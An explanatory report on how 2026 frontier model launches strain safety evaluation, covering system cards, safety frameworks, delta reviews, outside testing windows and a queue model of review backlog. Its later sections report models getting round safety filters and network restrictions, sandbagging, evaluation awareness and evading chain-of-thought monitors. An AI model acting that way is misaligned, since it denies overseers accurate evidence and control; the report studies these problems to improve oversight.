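# Can safety documentation and evaluation keep pace with back-to-back frontier model launches?

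## What is reviewed at a launch, and how to tell whether review is falling behind

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build many of the best-known ones, and each company presents one model at a time as its flagship, meaning its most capable. Before releasing a flagship, the company tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for a tendency to act against its instructions. The company publishes a long report on the results on the day of release. Most governments, researchers and customers have little other information about the model when it reaches them.

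In 2026 new flagships came weeks apart. TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, listed eight commercial releases between 9 and 18 November, including at least one flagship from each of the three companies. A reviewer who needs a month for each model cannot keep up by reviewing them one at a time. The practical question is how much of each model's review gets done, and by whom, before the next model replaces it.

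### The report, the policy behind it and the outside testers

The report is usually called a system card, though some developers call it a model card or safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) starts with a change log and a safety overview. It also covers training data, OpenAI's own use of the models, safeguards, and the models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (research that speeds up AI development). Other cards look quite different. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards, totaling roughly 476,000 words, and found that some mainly report capability scores, while others focus on safety tests or deployment decisions.

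A company's safety framework, a policy it publishes in advance, determines what it tests for and what it must do about a bad result. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of the three areas above. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that a model crosses its CB-1 threshold if it could give substantial help to people with only basic technical training who want to produce chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. Anthropic releases a CB-1 model with automated filters that detect and block requests for such help. Its higher CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. The central judgment at a launch is therefore whether the model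 has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough.

Outside evaluators check part of this work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three of them tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its release: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Frontier Design; and METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days after Fable 5.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) named the UK institute and Irregular as its outside testers on cybersecurity, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research among those on biology. The time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release is the testing window.

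Some outside evaluators review a model's system card without testing the model. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a research centre compared that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was, not how safe the model was.

### One launch, from training to publication

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough of the order of events to trace the checks.

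OpenAI's safeguards for Astra began with its own use of the model. Before release, the company concluded that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which called for internal safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many kinds of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks with no need for step-by-step human help. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, tightened access to them, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

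The next stage was internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work. Before allowing it, OpenAI ran alignment tests, which examine whether a model stays within its instructions and authority, and the results could block internal use. After a period of restricted use, OpenAI offered Astra more widely to staff as a coding agent. Software monitored all of the model's work involving tools and paged people who could stop it.

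OpenAI's staff ran most of the tests reported in the card. They measured how the model handled harmful requests and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in material the model reads. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Outsiders took part in jailbreak testing, and the security firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and published the card on the day of release.

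OpenAI kept revising the card. Six days after the launch, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and it removed a chart that had caused confusion. On day 19, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original runs, and it added an appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On day 26, it added another appendix on a new agent product. Anyone who finished reading the card in the first week missed the corrected scores and the appendices on the three additional products.

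Anthropic has also corrected its cards soon after publication. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. It also revised the findings of an outside evaluator, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of Eleos's report, which suggests that Eleos was still revising the report close to the launch. Most such corrections are minor, and publishing them is good practice, but they show that a card reviewed at launch may still be a draft.

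Reviewers without early access can only start on publication day. Mowshowitz published a reading of the GPT-6.2 card four days after the model's launch. That is enough time to find weak arguments in a card, but a reader who has only the card cannot rerun its tests.

### A year of launches

Most of the dates below come from the companies' announcements and system cards. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The table leaves out some models, including Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

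| Date | Company | Model | Kind of launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Flagship |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Flagship |
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Flagship for coding |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Flagship, restricted access |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Flagship |
| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Flagship (Sol) and two cheaper variants, limited preview |
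| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Below the flagship |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Flagship |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Flagship |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | New "leading model" |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Cheaper variants |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Flagship |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Flagship, general release |
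| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Cheaper variant |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Flagship (Astra) and cheaper variant |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Cheaper variant |

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so each pair counts here as one launch. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

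The gaps between launches in the Fable line are 84 days (9 June to 1 September) and 69 days (1 September to 9 November). OpenAI's last three flagships are 69 and 75 days apart, counting from the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of these models therefore stays the newest in its line for about ten to twelve weeks.

A model can lose its place as a company's leading model before its own line is updated. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes as the company's "new leading model", arrived 21 days after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores that put Opus 5.5 ahead of Fable 5.1 on almost every benchmark, for example 45.5% against 32.4% on a test of coding agents. The gaps between Anthropic's launches from June onward, counted across all its lines, are 84, 21 and 48 days.

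Launch dates are also less definite than they look in a table. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June after a US government directive, and restored it on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The same newsletter attributes the limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a government request. Google announced Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to the public 13 days later. The useful date for a tester with early access is the first day of access, and for everyone else it is the first day that both the model and its card are public.

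### Which launches need a full review

Many releases are small updates, so counting each one as a new flagship would exaggerate the review load. In August, OpenAI replaced some versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and, according to the update's card, applied the same safeguards as before. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several similar documents from the autumn, including an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Version numbers don't reliably show which launches are small. GPT-5.2 was a flagship, yet OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

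Cheaper variants get a lighter review by design. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not have crossed the company's higher thresholds because the stronger Opus 5.5 had not. It supported this with an index that combines many tests, on which Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus 169.12. For the smaller Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests on chemical and biological weapons and skipped the trials with human experts and participants.

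This is reasonable, but a cheaper model is not always less risky. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Sol and the more expensive Astra Critical in cybersecurity, though only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 separately for unintended behaviour, reasoning that a less capable model can still pose that kind of risk. A workable rule is to count a launch as a full review if the company presents the model as its most capable, or if the model is the company's first to cross a given threshold. Other launches count as shorter reviews, but seldom as no review at all.

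### A queue, as an illustration

Review keeps pace when the pile of unfinished reviews is not growing and each review ends while the model is still current. A simple queue makes the first condition exact. The pile grows whenever

launches per week × weeks per review > number of review teams.

The left-hand side is the number of teams the work would occupy full time. Suppose, as an illustration, that three companies each launch a flagship every ten weeks and that one review takes a team four weeks. (Four weeks is 20 business days, the testing period that the EU's code of practice gives as a guide.) There are then 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 launches a week, and reviewing them takes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 teams. A single team finishes only 0.25 reviews a week, so its backlog grows by one model every 20 weeks.

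Even a backlog of one model matters, because each waiting review delays the next one by four weeks. After 30 weeks, a newly launched model waits six weeks for its review to begin, and the review ends ten weeks after launch, just as the company replaces the model. After 50 weeks, the review begins only once the replacement is out. From then on, the team reviews only superseded models, although it has never stopped working and has never been more than 2.5 reviews behind.

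The assumed launch rate is close to the real one. After Fable 5 on 9 June, seven more flagships launched in the 23 weeks to 17 November, or 0.30 a week: GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. There were also at least eight lesser launches in that period: Sonnet 5, Opus 5, the August versions of GPT-5.6, the GPT-6 Sol and Luna pair, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If a team needs four weeks to review each flagship and one week for each lesser launch, the total is 36 weeks of work in 23 weeks, enough for nearly 1.6 teams. The assumed review length is less reliable than the launch rate, since a careful reading of the card may take days and a thorough set of new experiments may take much longer than a month.

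Averages also hide the effect of clustered launches. If reviews were shortened to three weeks, the three companies would need only 0.9 of a team, which looks sustainable. But if all three launched in the same week, as they nearly did in November, a single team would finish the reviews three, six and nine weeks later, and the company reviewed last would have a reviewed flagship for one week in ten.

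Evaluation teams also cannot always replace one another. A biology laboratory cannot clear a backlog of cybersecurity tests, so each specialism has its own queue, and the same few organisations appear across these queues. The UK AI Security Institute tested both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 before launches eight days apart. Its capacity to handle that overlap depended more on how many teams it had for the work than on the number of evaluators worldwide.

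Applying the test to an actual reviewer requires four dates for each model: when the reviewer first had access, when the model was released, when the review was finished, and when the successor was released. If the time from a model's release to its finished review grows from one model to the next, a backlog is forming. If reviews are regularly finished after the successor's release, review has already fallen behind, however good the individual reports are.

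Changing any of the formula's three terms can help. In the worked example, a single team would keep up if each review took three and a third weeks. A second team would more than cover the load. Alternatively, each company could launch every twelve weeks, the exact gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, instead of every ten. These changes are modest, but they only stop the backlog from growing. Clearing an existing backlog or absorbing a month like November takes more.

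A fourth remedy is to stop tying review to launches. Part of Anthropic's reporting already works this way. In August 2026 the company published a risk report covering its models and practices as a whole, which raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from very low to low. Its summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 start from that estimate and add tests of the new model. For work of this kind, the number of scheduled reports replaces the number of launches per week in the formula.

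## How developers decide what to test again and fit the tests into the schedule

When a new model is nearly ready, its developer has to decide how much of the previous model's assessment still holds. In a full assessment, the developer tests the new model against every capability threshold in its safety framework, usually with some work by human experts. In a delta review, the developer examines only what has changed since an earlier model and carries over its other conclusions. This can save weeks and is often sensible. For example, if a laboratory studied a model two months ago, a long laboratory study of a cheaper, weaker version would probably reveal little. But a delta review is sound only if the earlier conclusions were right and the new model is no more dangerous in the respects that nobody retested.

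### What triggers a full assessment

The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all leave room for delta reviews, but they measure change from different starting points.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule for when to test again. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a "critical capability assessment" before a new frontier model's first external release. The company repeats the assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and if those gains could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, staff run a lighter check after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. They look at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may add quick versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.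 They measure gains against the last version that went through the critical capability assessment. Whether a release gets the full assessment therefore depends partly on whether the company regards it as a new model or a version of an old one.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, requires the company to publish its most thorough assessment, a risk report on its models, every three to six months. Between reports, it must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card counts. If Anthropic finds that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

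OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. That includes every frontier model the company plans to release, significant changes in how it offers an existing model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

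None of these triggers gives a numerical threshold for how much more capable a model has to be. They use words like "material", "significantly" and "plausible", so the company decides whether a trigger has been met, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it decided correctly.

Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. Its first version, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company switched to a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computing power adjusted for efficiency gains) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It explained that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) adds that it finished the last round under the old rule three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation,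 the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Some of those tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques. The first developer to promise quarterly testing therefore found within about a year that the schedule was lowering the quality of its tests, at a time when launches were much less frequent than they are now.

A February 2026 rewrite introduced the risk reports, and the current version has no compute trigger. The July revision also allows a report to describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the writers can avoid last-minute changes. However, Opus 5.5 replaced Fable 5.1 as the company's leading model in less than 30 days, so a report could be published without covering the newest leading model.

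Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision was stricter. It added "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the company's main thresholds and prompt proportionate safeguards earlier. The company now has more thresholds to compare a model with when it runs a light check.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, with evidence that Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring and security rules that the company had put into practice in the meantime. Introducing safeguards before updating the policy that is supposed to specify them is better than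 the reverse, but it leaves outside reviewers without a current published standard to check the safeguards against.

### Judging Opus 5 by Mythos 5

Much of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 5, released 45 days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relied on comparison. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, so conclusions about Fable 5 could largely cover Opus 5 as well. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may omit its most laborious work, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic reasons that the results would be unlikely to change the assessment.

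The case was fairly good in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had tested both models directly. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz interprets the results as showing that Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 on two exploitation tests when it had two hours but fell behind when it had six. The UK AI Security Institute saw a smaller difference, judging both models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside them.

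Biology was harder to settle by comparing the two models. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology because of other evidence, including Opus 5's tendency to check its work unproductively and over-engineer solutions. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit" and that no such user would let the model idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study.

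His objection is a good one, because someone who wanted dangerous help could correct for both habits with better instructions. It doesn't show that Opus 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. If the two models were about equal and Mythos 5 was well short of the threshold, then Opus 5 was short of it too. But if Mythos 5 was close, a small difference between the models could have put Opus 5 over the threshold, and Anthropic allows itself to skip the kind of trials that might have measured how close Mythos 5 was.

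Anthropic also rated the risk of Opus 5 acting against its instructions as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating. In August, it raised its general estimate to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This made the July conclusion out of date, and did not depend on any change to Opus 5. Anyone relying on a delta review therefore needs to know which model and report each conclusion comes from, and whether the developer has since revised the original.

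When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can save time by assuming that it has. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Opus 5 had crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the matching safeguards. The exact answer then matters less, and the company doesn't have to spend weeks finding it. OpenAI similarly expects most of its launches to need few new safeguards. Assuming that a model has crossed a threshold works well when the matching safeguards already exist. Stronger safeguards may not exist yet for the next threshold up, so the company still has to find out whether the model has crossed it.

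### The Pro models

OpenAI sells a "Pro" version of some models for customers who will wait and pay for the best possible answer. On 5 March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro was probably the strongest model in the world for several kinds of risky work, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety test results.

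They supported this with published benchmark scores, comparing Pro with the leading models of two other companies.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hard-to-locate facts online (BrowseComp) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| Expert-level questions, with tools (HLE) | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Expert-level questions, no tools (HLE) | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
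| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |

The critics had noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools performed about as well as Opus 4.6 with them, at 78.3%. GPT-5.2 Pro also had no system card, and it had been out for 56 days when Opus 4.6, the first model that seemed to the critics to surpass it, was released. Their best guess was that the world's strongest model for some biology tasks had been on sale for about two months without public safety results.

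The critics then corrected their account. The practice went back at least to an earlier model, o3-pro, and others had already complained about it. Pro was also probably the Thinking model with extra computation, which produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best, rather than a separate model. The critics accepted they should have looked into this before publishing, and said that "SOTA [state-of-the-art] system" might be more accurate than "SOTA model".

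According to one commenter, the likely defence is that if OpenAI has established that the underlying model is safe to release, even to someone who builds hostile software around it, then OpenAI's own software for selecting answers adds no new danger. OpenAI reasoned similarly in its GPT-5 card, where it treated the Thinking model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro setting. It still tested Pro separately on biology, because the Thinking model was near the High threshold there and extra computation can raise scores. Its GPT-5.5 card takes a similar approach, with separate tests of Pro where the extra computation could materially change the risk.

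An exception near a threshold makes sense because a model that appears comfortably below the threshold on single attempts may be much closer to it when allowed several. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 30% of attempts. A system that makes five independent attempts and can always recognise a correct one would succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because real attempts are not independent and real selection is imperfect.

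OpenAI's framework largely resolves the dispute. It calls for capability tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best software available around the model. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking that way, the results should largely cover Pro, but they may not if it tested single answers at the normal setting. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported testing capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, but a model at that setting can still make only one attempt. The problem is not limited to OpenAI, since some of Anthropic's 2024 tests left out "best-of-N", a basic technique that takes the best of several attempts.

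The benchmark table does not show how much Pro adds, because it compares Pro with competitors' models and leaves out GPT-5.4 Thinking. The critics were right on the narrower point that a customer could buy a stronger system than the one on the card, and the public could not tell whether anyone had tested it for danger. When o3-pro appeared, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had written that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should just say so, which would take no testing time. Mahajan and the co-author went further and proposed a small standing team to run a fixed set of tests on each new release.

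### How small steps add up

Delta reviews can each be correct and still miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a company orders a full assessment only when a model is at least 50% more capable than its predecessor, and five successive models each improve by 10%. The fifth model would be 61% more capable than the model before the series began (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), but none of the five would have triggered a full assessment.

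The fault lies in the baseline. If the company compares each model with the last one that had a full assessment, the total reaches 46% after four steps and 61% after five, so the fifth model sets off the trigger. Google DeepMind's framework uses this kind of fixed baseline. Anthropic's rule for analyses between risk reports uses a moving one, because each system card that analyses a model's risks resets the baseline for the next model. Anthropic relies on scheduled risk reports to catch slow drift. With launches every ten weeks and reports at most six months apart, no more than three steps can accumulate between reports, or 33% in this example. OpenAI's rule depends on the distance to a threshold, so a series of small steps will not go unnoticed as long as someone keeps measuring that distance.

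Capability can't really be measured in percentages like these, and a small gain on general tests can hide a large one in a particular skill. But the choice of baseline model matters however capability is measured. A reviewer who reads that a model is "similar to its predecessor" should ask which model last had a full assessment, and how many launches ago that was.

The tests also have to stay the same, or the company has to rerun the old model on the new versions. OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests after it launched GPT-6 Astra, and on 22 September it added Astra's results on the new versions to the card so that readers could compare later models with it. Retesting a model already on sale is extra work that is easy to skip when the next launch is close.

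### What is automated and what still needs people

In April 2025, press reports said OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's article on the new Preparedness Framework that month. The framework says OpenAI changed its testing method because it could now improve models more often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up.

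OpenAI's framework divides testing into two parts. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may be near a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either judge whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group.

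This is a reasonable way to ration scarce expert time, but it relies heavily on the automated tests. While a deep dive can correct a false alarm, a test that wrongly shows a model is far from a threshold may lead the group to recommend no further action, and the error can persist until someone outside finds it. OpenAI's framework therefore also calls for periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work.

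Current practice is more mixed than the phrase "months to days" suggests. Automation has made some tests possible that people could never have carried out, such as the large simulation of coding work for GPT-6 Astra. Software also does most of the monitoring during training and internal use. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

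The hardest judgments still take weeks. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, it confirmed that it had in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Assessing this single threshold took 25 days, more than a third of the usual ten-week gap between flagships, although OpenAI was also working on safeguards during that time.

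Biology is the clearest case where tests still need people, because they measure how much a model helps a person. For the model behind Fable 5.2, Anthropic ran trials that gave participants 16 hours to complete a demanding project with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without the model. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

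The model saved experts a great deal of time, but other experts did not think the resulting plans would work. An automated test would have struggled to show both. The trials also have limits. Participants can only guess what they could have done alone, and 16 people is a small group. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results. More computers do little to speed up a trial like this, because somebody has to recruit the participants, give them 16 hours to work and find qualified graders to read what they wrote.

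### Why faster tests may settle less

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them or rules out a danger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that test problems had appeared in a model's training data, and built a new test. A perfect score can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not how much further the ability goes or whether the next model has more of it, which a delta review has to establish.

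Saturation is the biggest problem when a company wants to show that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided to write a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Five months later, Mowshowitz complained that the autonomy tests in the Opus 5 card were "fully saturated" and said he saw no sign of a fix.

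New tests take time to write, and models now quickly become too capable for them. But adding more and harder questions would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability, which is called sandbagging.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz describes as already highly aware, "including silently". The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. A delta review would normally count that as no change, but the newer model's scores are weaker evidence than the older model's because it was more likely to recognize when it was being tested and should behave well. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model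 produces before it answers.

The biology results for GPT-6.2 show how awkward this can be. OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra and a slight decline on some measures. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model detected some of the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. The results may also differ because the evaluators used different tests, and a model can easily improve on one and get worse on another. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

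Under OpenAI's framework, if the company cannot find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, it should assume the upper end of what the model might be able to do. The rule is sensible and quick to apply, provided that someone suspects sandbagging.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on "verbalized" grader awareness, in which the model writes that it is being graded. Counts of such remarks are useful for comparing models, but they give only a minimum for how often a model is aware of grading, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

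Automated review of a model's behaviour is also limited by sample size. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to grade 1,000 transcripts. If a check of that size found no cases of some bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), even if the transcripts were a random sample and the grader missed nothing. Some of the behaviour that matters is much rarer. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If one transcript in 10,000 contained such an attempt, a random sample of 1,000 would include none about 90% of the time. Daily use of a model produces enough of these rare cases to study, but only after the company has started using it.

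The grader may also miss problems in the material it reviews. Anthropic's automated audits failed to flag a model that the company had deliberately trained to be misaligned. We can't estimate from one failure how often audits miss real problems, but it does mean that a clean automated audit alone is weak evidence that a model is safe, however many scenarios it covers.

Developers also have to decide which version of the model to test. Testing a checkpoint before training has finished gives evaluators more time, but later training can change the model. Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Except where stated, the results in its Opus 5 card come from the final version with safeguards on. OpenAI may test capabilities on a special variant that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Both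 approaches are sound if the developer states clearly in the card which version produced which result. Late changes make this harder, as when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted which requests the models refuse. Jailbreak tests run before that adjustment don't describe the model customers will use, so a reviewer should look for results from after it.

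### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers still have to decide what the test results mean. Mowshowitz, who has read many of these cards, calls Anthropic's judgments about its thresholds "a function of vibes". He writes that the company gathers a lot of data, finds that the new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and then decides whether that is enough to reach a threshold. He adds that the decisions are good most of the time. For Fable 5.2, he agreed that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold and tentatively agreed that the risk of misaligned behaviour was low.

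He disagreed about automated AI research, where METR had just estimated that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's work. Part of the difficulty is how Anthropic defines the threshold, which is crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's overall rate of progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. In July it clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without crossing the threshold as written. To decide whether the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without its models, which no benchmark measures.

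Developers have to use some judgment, and a fixed score would have its own problems. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because they could miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its best tests kept changing. As a result, outsiders can't easily check its conclusions. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to state what higher score in the biology trials would have changed its decision. Writing that score down before the trial would take little time, and readers could then see whether Anthropic had changed the threshold when the next model came closer to it.

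## What outside evaluators can establish in days, and what takes weeks

Outside evaluators can check a developer's judgments before a launch, but they usually have much less time with the model than the developer does. OpenAI took 25 days to establish that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. SecureBio, one of the outside biology testers, had four business days with the same model. A few days are enough to run existing tests and find some flaws in a model's safeguards, but seldom enough to design new tests, repeat failed ones or confirm that the developer has fixed a flaw.

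### Published testing windows

Developers and evaluators have no standard way of reporting testing windows. The table below lists some they have published. The GPT-5 window comes from Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the windows for the two Claude Sonnet models. SecureBio disclosed its own window for Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

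| Model | Evaluator | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks | Longterm Wiki |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Five business days agreed, four received | NPR |
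| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning | OpenAI |

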